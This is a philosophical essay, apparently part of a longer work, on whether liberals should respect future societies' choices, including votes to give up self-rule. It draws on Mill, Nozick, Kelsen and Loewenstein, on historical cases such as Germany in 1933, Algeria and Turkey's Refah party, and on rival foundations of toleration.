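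A Canadian case shows how much money can matter to someone who wants to leave a group. Hutterites are Christians who own their property in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the colony's assets, but in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing. Other members who had doubts could see that leaving might mean starting again with no money, perhaps in middle age.

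A ban on dissent also keeps people from learning about alternatives. An honest book about life in a freer country would probably count as criticism, and so would a letter home from an emigrant who liked living there. Citizens might then have a legal right to leave without knowing why they might want to.

Young children cannot leave at all, so they depend on what adults let them learn. According to Heyd's summary, the philosopher Moshe Halbertal defends kibbutz and Orthodox Jewish schools that teach particular values without aiming for pupils to choose their own, and he sees no grounds here for public interference. One can agree with him and still object to a school that hides other ways of life, since a pupil who has learned one faith thoroughly can still leave at eighteen if she knows that alternatives exist.

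Settlers on an isolated world might know all about other societies but have no way to reach them. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to get there. A settler who turned against the colony's government at thirty would be at least seventy-two by the time she got back, assuming the government owned a suitable ship and let her board it. Kukathas's groups exist inside a larger society that is open to people who leave them, but this colony has no such society around it. The first settlers may have accepted this isolation when they set out, but their grandchildren had no choice about it.

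The colony could provide a partial substitute by letting dissenters found their own town on the same planet. They would need a fair share of the tools, perhaps a fair share of the breathable air, and the freedom to make their own laws. If the government refused, they would have a stronger claim to outside help than dissenters who could move to a neighboring country, but they would also be much harder to help.

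## Descendants who vote to end their own self-rule

After outlawing dissent, the society in the closure case votes by a large majority to give all power to its guardians, who cannot be removed and will choose their own successors. A liberal who respects self-determination has to decide whether to respect a vote to end it. Philosophers have asked a similar question about a person who wants to become a slave.

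### Selling oneself into slavery

In England in 1859, a contract to sell oneself as a slave was void. Mill thought the law was right, for roughly these reasons:

1. We leave people's voluntary acts alone, unless they affect others, out of regard for their liberty.
2. A man's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable or at least bearable, and he usually does best by pursuing his own good in his own way.
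3. If he sells himself, he gives up all use of his liberty after that one act, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide.
4. He can no longer leave, so the fact that he stays is no evidence that the arrangement suits him.
5. The principle of freedom therefore cannot require that he should be "free not to be free".

This conclusion is fairly narrow. Mill denies only that the law should hold a man to his agreement to serve a master if he later walks out. He does not propose to punish a man who stays for forty years because he likes it. Mill also thought the reasoning applied well beyond slavery, and that contracts about money were perhaps the only ones people should never be free to withdraw from.

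In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) wrote that he believed a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery. He saw ownership as a bundle of separate rights that the owner can sell, and he saw no reason to treat a person's rights over himself differently. He thought a free system would also let people bind themselves never to make such a sale.

The philosopher David Ellerman thinks liberals usually dismiss voluntary slavery too easily. He published an ironic defence of it under a pseudonym in 1982, and he reports in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* (1995) that most readers apparently missed the irony. His own objection is that people cannot hand over responsibility for what they do. A slave who commits murder on her owner's orders is still a murderer, so no contract can have made her a mere tool. Ellerman accepts that the same reasoning condemns ordinary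 employment, which many people will take as a reason to doubt his argument.

### The value of future freedom and the limits of consent

Mill's argument against slave contracts appeals both to the value of future freedom and to the limits of consent. If such a contract is void because it destroys so much future freedom, the same reason would count against choices that liberals normally allow, such as climbing a mountain with a one-in-three chance of dying. It also would not rule out every slave contract. A mother might sell herself to pay a ransom that frees her three children, which would probably leave more freedom in the world than before.

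The contract may instead be void because consent has to last, as it does for the novice who begs to be let out of her years of pain. This would explain why the man may serve for forty years if he can quit. It less easily explains why we hold people to debts they now regret, but a borrower owes only money and still controls the rest of her life, whereas a slave has signed away all her later decisions.

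I think consent is a better foundation than the amount of freedom people have. If only the amount of freedom mattered, guardians who gave everyone more options than a quarrelsome parliament did could be an improvement, but if consent matters, they still need the agreement of the people they rule.

### From one person to a people

A man who sells himself binds only himself, but the guardians will also rule people who have not been born yet. This suggests an argument against the vote:

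1. Self-determination is a group's control over its own laws, values and future.
2. A permanent transfer of power settles who will govern everyone born after it.
3. Those people took no part in the transfer and can never undo it.
4. They therefore live under the rule of others, namely the voters who set up the arrangement and the guardians who run it.
5. Respect for self-determination therefore does not protect the permanence of the vote, however freely people voted.

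Nozick could accept this argument. Soon after saying that people may sell themselves, he adds that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another". If everybody contracted out of a free society, he says, that society would start up again when the next generation came of age.

He also tells a satirical story in which people raise money by selling shares in themselves. After much trading, everyone owns one share in everyone else, and a single mass meeting decides how they all may live. Then some of the young refuse to join. Some of the corporation's board members say that the young consented by growing up under its protection, and one says that whoever owns the parents owns the children. Neither claim wins much support. The young are free to leave for Mars, but no settlement there has lasted more than six months.

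Mill and Nozick therefore disagree about whether a person may sell himself into slavery, but they can agree that the sale would not bind his children. Ellerman, in *Inalienable Rights*, points out that Nozick would uphold a contract in which people give up their political rights. But on Nozick's principles, the contract would bind only the people who signed it.

Someone who believes, like Ferrara, that a people is a single author across all its generations could reply that a vote to end self-rule binds nobody else. But a single agent that votes away its self-rule resembles a man selling himself into slavery, so Mill's argument applies directly. It would also be odd for one generation to decide on behalf of all of them whether the others may have a say.

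A better objection is that every generation binds its successors. Children grow up with a language, a national debt and a constitution they never chose, and some earlier decisions, such as giving away a province, can't be reversed. These decisions remove some options but leave later people able to decide what to do with the rest, whereas the guardians take away the power to decide. The difference is partly one of degree, since a vote is of little use to people who inherit a poisoned desert. A permanent free speech clause also binds later people, but they remain free to argue against it.

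So far, no transfer of power has been permanent. In 1660 the Danish estates gave Frederick III hereditary rule, and he and his successors governed as absolute monarchs until 1848. But the Danes who were born and died under absolute kings had no more say than if absolute rule had lasted forever. Schmidt reports a worry that artificial superintelligence could let an authoritarian leader entrench his power even beyond his own lifetime.

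### Changing the details of the vote

The table varies three details of the vote: whether it is unanimous, whether the voters can undo it, and whether they will have children.

| Vote | Can people undo it? | Later children? | Whom does it bind without their agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Yes | No | Nobody for long |
| Majority | Yes | No | The minority, until it wins a later vote |
| Unanimous | No | No | Anyone who changes their mind |
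| Majority | No | No | The minority for life, and anyone who changes their mind |
| Unanimous | Yes | Yes | Children, until they can vote |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Children until they can vote, and the minority until it wins |
| Unanimous | No | Yes | Anyone who changes their mind, and every later generation |
| Majority | No | Yes | The minority, anyone who changes their mind, and every later generation |

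The argument from later generations doesn't apply to a unanimous and permanent vote by people who will never have children. For example, a thousand settlers on a remote planet might all agree to obey one ruler until the last of them dies. Mill would release any settler who came to regret the agreement, and Nozick would presumably hold her to it. Mill's position would be more attractive if the settlers had very long lives, because a woman who voted at thirty might have little in common with herself at nine hundred. Binding her would seem almost as strange as binding a descendant.

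If only a majority of the settlers vote for the ruler, Nozick should object too, because on his view nobody can sell someone else's rights, and the outvoted settlers never agreed to sell their political rights.

A society that appoints guardians for ten years and can dismiss them is still governing itself, even if the choice is foolish. But the power to dismiss them has to be real. If the guardians run the police and the newspapers and count the votes, a legal right to dismiss them may be worthless.

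Another defect in the closure case is that nobody can lawfully argue against the transfer, because dissent is already a crime when people vote on the guardians. This remains a defect even if the majority gave up criticism freely, after a free debate. If a man freely takes a pill that stops him from doubting anything and then signs a contract, his choice to take the pill doesn't make his signature better evidence of what he would want with a clear head.

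If the vote has no authority to bind later generations, grandchildren who ignore the guardians and hold an election do not wrong their grandparents. It is harder to say whether anyone may stop the grandparents from voting to end self-rule.

### Kelsen and Loewenstein on defending democracy

The jurist Hans Kelsen thought democrats may not use undemocratic means to stop a majority. He wrote in 1932, when the German republic was close to collapse, that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, translate a passage in which he tells democrats to stay faithful to their flag "even when the ship is sinking". He hoped liberty would return all the more passionately after a defeat. He still held this view after the war, although the Nazis had persecuted him because of his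 Jewish origins.

Kelsen believed that nobody can know absolute political values, so no individual has a right to impose a view on everyone else. On this view, a society has the most political freedom when its laws agree with the wishes of as many people as possible. He also expected majorities and minorities to compromise. He would tolerate peaceful arguments for dictatorship but not violence, although he admitted it might be hard to tell spreading an idea from preparing a coup.

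Baume and Ragazzoni find weak points in this reasoning. Some minorities, such as religious or linguistic ones, may have no realistic hope of becoming a majority, and Kelsen never really explains why a majority would restrain itself.

Kelsen's reasons also count against a vote for permanent guardians. He thought a minority must have a full opportunity to become the majority, because what is right today may be wrong tomorrow. Permanent guardians would end that opportunity. Kelsen could consistently say that the majority has no good claim to make its choice permanent and that the minority still may not use force to prevent it. So his position on what democrats may do does not commit him to approving of the result.

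Karl Loewenstein, a German political scientist who had moved to the United States, thought this kind of restraint was suicidal. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascists had used free speech, elections and parliamentary seats to destroy the system that provided them. "Democracy must become militant", he wrote, meaning that it should restrict the political rights of movements that aim to abolish it. He compared this to wartime, when democracies suspend some rights temporarily, and he was willing to act "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

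Loewenstein admitted that governments cannot suppress an idea for long. Germany banned socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats revived. But he insisted that fascism was only a technique for getting power, and that governments could defeat it by outlawing its tools, such as private armies and political uniforms.

This premise fits poorly when descendants vote to end their self-rule because they sincerely believe that wise guardians would govern better than voters. They are acting on an idea and may not wear uniforms at all, and Loewenstein gives no reason to think that a ban would work against them. His comparison with war is more useful, because a government can restore a right it has suspended, but nobody can take back a vote for irremovable guardians. It would be strange to refuse a short restriction in the name of freedom if it were the only way to prevent a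 permanent one.

Baume and Ragazzoni discuss the reply of two modern critics, Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, who argue that any line between friends and enemies of democracy is partly arbitrary, and that whoever draws it can use it to exclude ordinary rivals. West Germany, for example, kept some people with far-left sympathies out of the civil service. Popper and Rawls would limit this risk by asking for evidence of a serious danger first, but somebody would still have to judge that evidence.

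### Germany in 1933

President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire in the parliament building, an emergency decree of 28 February suspended basic civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of opponents. The Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote on 5 March, which gave them 288 of the 647 seats. On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution.

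Only the Social Democrats voted against the Enabling Act of 1933. All 81 Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or in exile, and 26 Social Democrats were also missing. If all of these deputies had attended and voted no, the 444 votes in favour would still have just exceeded the two-thirds majority the constitution required. But stormtroopers surrounded and filled the building, so the count is poor evidence of what the deputies would have done without threats.

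The Enabling Act shows that a parliament can give a dictatorship legal form, but not that a free people chose to end its self-rule, because the Nazis never won a majority in a free election. The act was due to lapse after four years, but the government banned all other parties in July 1933, and an all-Nazi Reichstag renewed the act in 1937 and again in 1939.

Loewenstein blamed the Weimar Republic's fall on its half-hearted defences. A national ban on political uniforms in 1932, for instance, lasted less than two months. He may be right, but stronger defensive powers help a democracy only while its defenders hold them. The Nazis destroyed civil liberties with an emergency power that the constitution had provided to protect the republic.

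### Algeria in 1992

Algeria had been a one-party state until 1989. The Islamic Salvation Front won 188 of the 231 seats decided in the first round of the country's first multi-party parliamentary election, on 26 December 1991. It received about 47 per cent of the valid votes, from roughly a quarter of registered voters. It needed only 28 more seats for a majority. The army forced President Chadli Bendjedid to resign on 11 January 1992. The authorities cancelled the second round, due on 16 January, and banned the party in March. Estimates of the deaths in the civil war that followed commonly range from 100,000 to 200,000.

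Supporters of the cancellation feared that the election would be Algeria's last. The American diplomat Edward Djerejian described the general worry that year as "one person, one vote, one time". One of the party's leaders, Ali Belhadj, had openly condemned democracy, but others were more willing to work with elections, and nobody can know what the party would have done in office.

Algeria is therefore strong evidence that using force to keep voters from losing their self-rule can be disastrous, though it does little to establish whether Algerian voters would have lost theirs. It is also an awkward example of militant democracy, because the generals had never depended on voters for their power and were protecting their own position as well as, perhaps, the country's future elections.

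### Turkey and the Refah judgment

Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the Islamist Refah (Welfare) Party in January 1998 for activities against secularism, and barred some of its leaders from joining any other party for five years. Refah had won about 21 per cent of the vote and 158 of 550 seats in December 1995, more than any rival, and had led a coalition government for about a year. According to Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey*, a 1997 poll projected that it might win 67 per cent at the next general election.

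On 31 July 2001, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by four votes to three. The dissenting judges called the ban disproportionate and noted that Refah was reportedly the fifteenth party the Turkish court had dissolved in recent times. On 13 February 2003, in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, all seventeen judges of the European court's Grand Chamber upheld the ban. They held that a state based on sharia, Islamic religious law, would be incompatible with democracy, that some Refah leaders had left open the use of force, and that a state need not wait until such a party begins to carry out its plans.

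The ruling establishes that European human rights law sometimes permits a government to act early against a popular party. Refah had not ended elections during its year in office, and the ruling doesn't prove that it would have. The ban also didn't keep the party's politicians out of power. Former members, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a new party that won a large parliamentary majority in November 2002, three months before the final judgment. Erdoğan's governments later jailed many critics. Some people may conclude from this that the judges were right to worry, but the ban didn't prevent the jailings.

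None of the three countries held a free vote to abolish elections forever, so none is an example of the closure case. Still, these countries make me more cautious about banning parties than Loewenstein was. Mill's treatment of the slave contract suggests a milder policy, in which courts let people elect guardians but refuse to treat the choice as final. This would respect both the voters and their children, as long as the guardians obeyed the courts. If the guardians were likely to seize the courts as soon as they took office, the policy would be useless, and Loewenstein's case for acting earlier would be much stronger.

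### Dystopias that people want

The closure case might also end in a society that almost everyone likes. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) discusses existential catastrophes, events that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. One kind is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but gets stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. According to the EA Forum's summary, Ord sorts these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. His examples of desired dystopias include a world that forever fails to recognise some serious injustice and a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion.

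Someone who endorses outcomes only because of the procedure that produced them can still make some objections to a dystopia that people want. Later generations did not choose it, and a minority may hate it. Its popularity may also be poor evidence that it is good for people, since Mill's point about the slave applies to anyone who cannot leave or hear the alternatives. For example, if the guardians run every school, most children will probably grow up to admire them.

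But suppose we remove these faults. The guardians resign, the schools teach every point of view, and each generation holds an open debate and a fair vote. Nearly everyone still chooses the same narrow, joyless religion each time, and the few who dislike it leave without difficulty. The future is no longer locked in, because people could change it whenever they liked, but they never do, and their lives are as poor as before. Someone who judges only by procedure has nothing left to object to, but anyone who thought the religion made life nearly worthless still has the same reason to think so.

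The procedural view also fails to distinguish this future from much better ones. Rule by irremovable guardians would have the same procedural faults whether it brought a thousand years of art, friendship and good health or a thousand years of dreary prayer. A liberal who says the second future is worse needs a view about what makes lives go well, and the people living in that future may not share it.

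## Whether respect for self-determination is itself a contested value

A liberal who calls the joyless but freely chosen religion a bad future relies on a view about good lives that its followers may reject. The liberal's reason for leaving them alone is respect for people's free choices, but they may not think free choices matter either.

### The dilemma

Suppose people in the distant future believe that everyone should live as the elders direct. They drifted into this belief without pressure from anyone, and they would be puzzled to hear that somebody respects them for having chosen it. A liberal who wants to accept their values has two options:

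- The liberal can accept these values because the people chose them freely. This relies on the value of free choice, which they reject.
- The liberal can set that value aside so as not to impose it. The fact that they chose their way of life is then no reason to defer to them.

The dilemma is less strict than it seems. Monks who have vowed obedience may care little about choice, but they would still object if an army closed their monastery. A liberal who leaves the monastery open forces nothing on them, even if they don't share the liberal's reason for doing so. Someone who no longer values free choice may also have other reasons for restraint, such as wanting peace or doubting their own judgment.

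Some people who press the objection think liberals are inconsistent, because they claim to accept whatever people choose but refuse to accept persecution. The philosopher Rebecca Lowe replies that liberals believe "many things go", not that anything goes. A person can think there are many good ways to live without thinking that enslaving people is one of them. This reply works for any liberal who never promised to accept everything. Lowe responds similarly to the charge that democracy is incoherent because citizens can vote it away. A country that does this stops being a democracy, which shows that democracies can be unstable without making the idea of democracy incoherent.

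Others complain that liberals claim to be neutral while favoring one side. Kymlicka points out that a state can be neutral in how it justifies its policies, never defending them by ranking some ways of life above others, without being neutral in their effects. Its policies will still help some ways of life more than others, because those that can't keep their followers will shrink. A free public library, for example, will probably draw more young members away from a strict sect than from the local football club. Liberals think the difference between coercing a sect and letting it shrink is very important, but, as Williams noted, it matters little to the sect's elders.

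The most serious complaint is that liberals, even if they are consistent and open about taking sides, cannot justify themselves to people who care nothing for autonomy. Williams doubted that any argument of principle could persuade such people, however rational, to prefer a state that lets their values decay to one that enforces them. Philosophers have proposed several foundations for toleration, many hoping to find one that more people could accept.

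### Autonomy

The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz derived toleration from autonomy, in work that includes *Autonomy, toleration, and the harm principle*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous life is one that a person largely makes through their own choices. This requires an adequate range of worthwhile options.
2. Many worthwhile lives are incompatible. The same woman cannot be a contemplative nun and bring up six children.
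3. People who develop the virtues of one life tend to be impatient with people who lack them. A bold entrepreneur may despise a cautious archivist.
4. Anyone who values autonomy therefore has to put up with people whose different virtues, and matching faults, they find irritating.

According to *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue morally good ends. He thought the state may encourage good lives and discourage bad ones, but should use coercion only to prevent harm.

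Raz's view gives a clear answer in the cruelty case, since a free choice to torment others has no value that anyone needs to respect. On his view, the guardians in the closure case also act wrongly, because they take away people's options. The paperclip case is more awkward. If making paperclips all day is worthless, choosing it freely doesn't make it worthwhile. Raz can still oppose imprisoning the makers, because prison would damage their autonomy in everything else they do. But he could accept a government taxing paperclips and subsidising music.

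Raz also thought autonomy matters so much to modern people partly because modern societies require them to choose their own careers, homes and spouses, and their lives go badly if they choose badly. He allowed that people in other kinds of society could live well without much autonomy. Descendants whose elders arrange all these things for them might also live well that way. If so, Raz's argument would give a liberal little reason to respect their choices simply because they are theirs.

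Kymlicka relies on the narrower idea that people have a basic interest in being able to question and revise their aims, because those aims may turn out not to be worth pursuing. He supports it with the example of the Ottoman Empire, which for about five centuries let Greek Orthodox, Armenian Orthodox and Jewish communities, known as millets, run their own religious affairs. The faiths mostly left each other alone, but each could punish its own heretics. Kymlicka concludes that the need for peace between groups cannot explain why individuals should be free to dissent within them, and that liberals must appeal to autonomy to explain it.

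In the closure case, the majority could sign a treaty of mutual respect with every neighbouring society and still keep all its critics in prison. On Kymlicka's autonomy-based account, imprisoning the critics is wrong, and the paperclip makers are protected as long as they can change their minds. The account is less helpful in the cruelty case, because some of the victims may never have been able to form a plan of life, let alone revise one, and torturing them is wrong for reasons other than their lack of autonomy.

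Kymlicka separates the question of which principles are right from the question of whether to impose them. Before intervening in a group that rejects autonomy, he would ask how badly it violates people's rights, how many members agree with the restrictions, whether members can leave, and what was promised in earlier treaties. A liberal can therefore believe that autonomy is good for everybody and still negotiate with people who disagree.

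### Halbertal's reply

Rawls and Kymlicka both mention Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians until his conversion on the road to Damascus and then became the apostle Paul. They take him as evidence that people can revise even their deepest commitments. Halbertal thinks Paul is a poor example of autonomy. Paul would have said that the conversion happened to him, that no argument led him to it, and that it made him a new person. He had no wish to go on comparing religions afterwards.

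If toleration protected only people's ability to revise their aims rationally, it would be hard to explain why nobody may force Paul back into his old life. Halbertal answers that Paul's faith means so much to him that tearing him away from it would do him terrible harm. He compares this protection to people's rights over their bodies and property, which they have whether or not they have ever reflected on them.

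This harm argument suits the paperclip makers well, because they may never have thought about why they love paperclips and may be unable to stop. It could also persuade many descendants who reject autonomy, because people who obey their elders without question still suffer if somebody forces them away from everything they care about. Halbertal denies this protection to people who refuse it to others. He therefore objects to the Pueblo practice, described by Kymlicka, of denying housing benefits to members who become Protestants.

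The harm argument is weak where a society stops people from ever forming the commitment it dislikes. Children who grow up loving the guardians' philosophy, and never doubt it, lose nothing they care about. Halbertal accepts schools that leave out other ways of life, but he assumes that pupils can find those ways of life for themselves in a pluralistic society. The guardians would remove that chance. Under his argument, what they do to a woman who starts to doubt is clearly wrong, but it is less clear that they are wrong to make sure nobody ever doubts. Under Kymlicka's argument both are wrong, which is the main advantage of keeping autonomy.

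### Political liberalism

Rawls came to worry that a liberalism built on autonomy was another sectarian doctrine. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he looked for principles of justice that people could endorse for different reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because he believes God wants only sincere faith, while an atheist supports it because she values thinking for herself. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. For political purposes, citizens treat one another as able to revise their beliefs about how to live, even though a believer may privately find it unthinkable to question her faith.

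Kymlicka objects that accepting autonomy in politics has consequences outside politics. When the Supreme Court of Canada let the Hutterite colony keep all its property, Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that religious freedom includes freedom to abandon a religion, and that members who would leave with nothing did not really have that freedom. Kymlicka thinks Rawls's idea of a citizen implies this. A Hutterite who accepts the idea "for political purposes" therefore accepts a limit on her church's power over its members, and it is hard to see why she would unless she already valued autonomy.

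Rawls could answer that he is addressing only reasonable people, who will offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. A Hutterite may have her own reasons to do this, since her ancestors fled persecution. But Rawls took his idea of free and equal citizens from the public culture of constitutional democracies. Descendants may have no such culture, and agreement between today's Catholics and atheists is little evidence that people in the year 3000 would agree with them.

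The paperclip makers are reasonable in Rawls's sense, but a majority that jails its critics is not. The cruelty case depends largely on whether the victims could be citizens, who for Rawls have a sense of justice and can form a view of how to live. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but he did not think his theory of justice explained why.

### Conscience and diversity

Kukathas asks people to accept less than Rawls asks them to. Someone who doesn't want to choose her own way of life may still care a great deal about not having to do what she believes is wrong, so freedom of conscience could appeal to many people who reject autonomy. It protects the paperclip makers, and also dissenters, at least to the extent that they can leave. But some of the victims in the cruelty case may have no conscience, and it isn't clear that freedom of conscience would protect them.

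Kukathas does not claim to have escaped the dilemma. In the interview with Powell, he sums up the liberal attitude as live and let live, but adds that every account of liberalism defends some substantive view. Liberals who say that slavery or racism is unacceptable are doing more than tolerating people who differ from them. Their own prejudices also affect the compromises they propose.

The political philosopher William Galston defends toleration with claims about what is good. At a panel recorded in the Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002), he said he had started as an admirer of Aristotle, who thought one way of life was best. Galston came to agree with Isaiah Berlin that there are many real goods and no common scale for ranking them. He also defends "expressive liberty", the freedom of individuals and groups to live by their deepest beliefs about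 what gives life meaning. He gave the examples of persecuted Jews in fifteenth-century Spain and gay people in the United States, who wanted their outward lives to match those beliefs.

Galston concludes that governments should accommodate diversity as far as they can. For example, he thinks laws against employment discrimination should not force the Catholic Church to ordain women. On a panel with Galston, the political theorist Stephen Macedo objected that value pluralism does not support a general presumption in favor of diversity. If there are many goods and no fixed ranking, he said, diversity is one consideration among others and should not automatically get extra weight against children's interests or equality.

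Macedo seems right about this. Many ways of life can be good even if it isn't important for any one society to contain them all. Valuing diversity also gives odd results in the test cases. A civilization that tortures people adds variety to the universe, while one that fills most of it with paperclips makes it more monotonous. Galston avoids the first result by refusing to accommodate groups that oppress their members, and expressive liberty protects the paperclip makers, but neither answer depends on diversity.

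He also insisted that value pluralism and expressive liberty are claims about what is true and might be mistaken. Descendants who think there is only one good life could not accept his reasons without giving up that belief.

### Peaceful coexistence

The British philosopher John Gray, in *Two Faces of Liberalism*, argues that the liberal state began as a search for a modus vivendi, meaning terms on which people with different ways of life can live together. He thinks liberals should return to that search and stop hoping that everyone will eventually agree on the best way to live.

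Peace is easier to justify to outsiders than any other foundation, because even a fanatic can see the point of a truce with someone he cannot defeat. But a truce protects only people who could cause trouble. The citizens in the cruelty case have nothing to fear from their victims, and the majority in the closure case may have little to fear from a few critics. Halbertal makes the related point that weaker communities under the Ottomans had no choice about being tolerant. Forst adds that a truce between equals may not last, because a group that grows stronger may no longer see a reason to keep it.

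Gray relies on more than peace. He thinks some evils, such as torture, ruin any human life, and that a government today is legitimate only if its citizens can remove it without violence. These standards would rule out the guardians, and also the cruelty if he extended them to all sentient beings. But descendants might reject these moral standards, so Gray needs a way to defend them to those who do.

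### Reasons and uncertainty

Forst rejects autonomy as the foundation of toleration because a person can reasonably doubt that only a chosen life is a good one. Someone who inherits a way of life and never considers another may be just as happy as someone who chose theirs. He begins instead with a right to justification, which means that nobody may impose rules on other people that those people, as equals, could reasonably reject. He also takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Pierre Bayle the idea that religious faith goes beyond anything reason alone can establish, so even a believer's complete certainty is not a good enough reason to coerce someone who doesn't share the faith.

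This foundation is attractive partly because people can want reasons without wanting autonomy. A man who hopes to spend his life obeying a wise ruler may still ask why he should obey this one. The right to justification supports leaving the paperclip makers alone and counts strongly against the guardians, who will rule people they never had to persuade. In the cruelty case, victims who cannot understand reasons would need someone to speak for them, and the citizens would first have to agree that the victims count. Thomas Besch accepts that everyone affected should be able to find the limits of toleration equally justifiable, but he disputes Forst's test for this. He also argues that taking part in justification protects people only if their contributions carry real weight.

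In his reply to Newey, Forst admits that he assumes there is a level of justification above the conflicts themselves, and he sees no alternative for anyone who wants an impartial account of toleration. But a ruler who thinks the strong owe the weak no explanation does not contradict himself by giving orders without one. Like Rawls's intolerant sect, he would have no grounds to complain if a stronger power ordered him about, though that doesn't give him a reason to change his mind.

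Schmidt's case for keeping options open is different because it rests partly on the chance that people are mistaken. Schmidt argues that a fundamentalist theocracy may have a small chance of being the best political system, but is far worse than liberal democracy on many credible moral views, so a person who is unsure which view is right should avoid it. Descendants who don't care about autonomy can still accept this reasoning, as long as they admit that they might be wrong.

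By Schmidt's approach, the closure case is wrong because nobody could correct a mistake, and the citizens in the cruelty case have a strong reason to stop. The result for the paperclip case is mixed, because leaving the makers free keeps their options open, but a galaxy of paperclips would be very hard to turn back into anything else. The approach also requires someone to decide which moral views are credible. A person who was ninety per cent sure of the guardians' philosophy might hedge the other way by locking it in before anyone could abandon it.

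The table shows whether each foundation gives a reason to leave the choice alone. A "no" means only that the foundation gives no such reason; outsiders may still have other reasons to do so.

| Foundation | Paperclip case | Cruelty case | Closure case | What descendants would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Yes, if the makers can reconsider | No, but the wrong to some victims needs another explanation | No | It matters that people can choose or revise how they live |
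| Harm to what people care about | Yes | No | No for punishing doubters, unclear for preventing doubt | It is bad to tear people away from what they love |
| Political liberalism | Yes | No if the victims could be citizens, otherwise unclear | No | Citizens owe each other fair terms |
| Conscience | Yes | Unclear if the victims have no conscience | No if critics cannot leave | Nobody should have to act against their conscience |
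| Diversity and expressive liberty | Yes | No | No | There are many real goods |
| Peace alone | Yes | Yes, if the victims cannot fight back | Yes, if the critics are weak | Peace is better than war |
| Right to justification | Yes | No, if someone can speak for the victims | No | People owe each other reasons |
| Keeping options open | Mostly | No | No | They might be mistaken |

Justifying respect for self-determination by peace alone requires the least of descendants but gives the worst answers. Every other justification depends on a moral premise, or at least some doubt, that descendants could lack.

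### Admitting the commitment

Liberals could admit that respect for self-determination is a contested value. Carlsmith grants that liberalism takes a stand and is not a "neutral arbiter". He thinks that distinguishing peaceful paperclip makers from people who want torture chambers probably requires specifically human values, or at least values that some possible agents would not share.

Preference utilitarians seem more neutral because they try to satisfy everyone's preferences and add none of their own. Carlsmith sees why this appeals to people who dislike imposing their will on the world, but he thinks the theory fails, particularly in its treatment of sadists. If every preference counts, a sadist's wish to hurt someone is a reason to let him do it, and enough sadists might outweigh one victim. Lowe similarly worries that people who always want to compromise would have to accommodate slavery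 merely because someone defended it.

It seems a value can be binding without being neutral. The rule against murder is not neutral between murderers and everyone else, but it still binds murderers who reject it. If a duty were binding only when everyone accepted it, any one person could cancel it by rejecting it.

A theocrat might also admit that his commitment is not neutral and hold it anyway, so candour alone does not make the liberal's position better than his. A more relevant difference is that the theocrat wants everyone to live by his religion, while the liberal lets him live by it with anyone who is willing. This may be little comfort to him if he believes his neighbours are going to hell, but he still gives up much less under the liberal's rule than they would under his.

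Being open about the commitment to self-determination also helps a liberal decide where to insist on it. In a future society, elders might arrange every marriage, and everyone, including the young, might be glad of this and free to refuse. Someone who values autonomy may think these people are missing something important. But if they hurt nobody and hold nobody against their will, the liberal can keep that opinion and leave them alone, though the commitment requires more of the liberal when a bride refuses.

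### Whether rejection is evidence

Descendants who reject autonomy may have discovered that it was never very important. How much their opinion counts depends on how they formed it. Suppose millions of people had lived both with and without a wide choice of careers, spouses and religions, and most said that choosing had made them anxious and lonely. That would be good evidence that choice matters less to people like them than liberals believe. If they had never met anyone who chose, or if the police had arrested everyone who praised choosing, their agreement would mainly reflect the effects of schooling and policing.

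This test trusts opinions that people form through open inquiry, which liberals value, but that need not bias it toward liberalism. A person can value inquiry as a way of finding things out without thinking that a self-chosen life is best. An astronomer who joins a strict religious order and obeys her abbot in everything else still wants her telescope to work. The guardians also need accurate reports if they want to know whether their subjects are really content.

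Descendants who reject autonomy might also be right about themselves without showing that people today are wrong to value it. If their minds were very different from ours, autonomy might be good for us but useless to them. The philosopher Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, mentions the view that autonomy is good only for people who pursue it, or who would pursue it under favourable conditions. On the first version, contented subjects who don't want autonomy lose nothing by lacking it. To apply the second, someone has to say which conditions are favourable.

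### What descendants would want on reflection

Descendants' actual opinions may come from propaganda, so one option is to defer instead to what they would value if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully. This seems to filter out brainwashing without imposing anyone else's values.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed something similar for the present generation, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". As Carlsmith describes it, a very advanced AI system would do what people alive now would want if they were idealised in certain ways, to the extent that their idealised selves agreed. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid the mistake the ancient Greeks would have made by imposing their values on the whole future, including values they would have given up had they understood more.

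The simplest kind of idealisation corrects only false beliefs and contradictions. This might be enough in the cruelty case if the citizens wrongly thought their victims felt nothing, but it would not change citizens who knew about the pain and did not mind it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" who wants to make others suffer and whose wishes are perfectly consistent. We could get a kinder answer from him by requiring ideal judges to imagine their victims' pain vividly and sympathise with it. That is probably a good requirement, but anyone who adds it already assumes that sympathy is a better guide than indifference.

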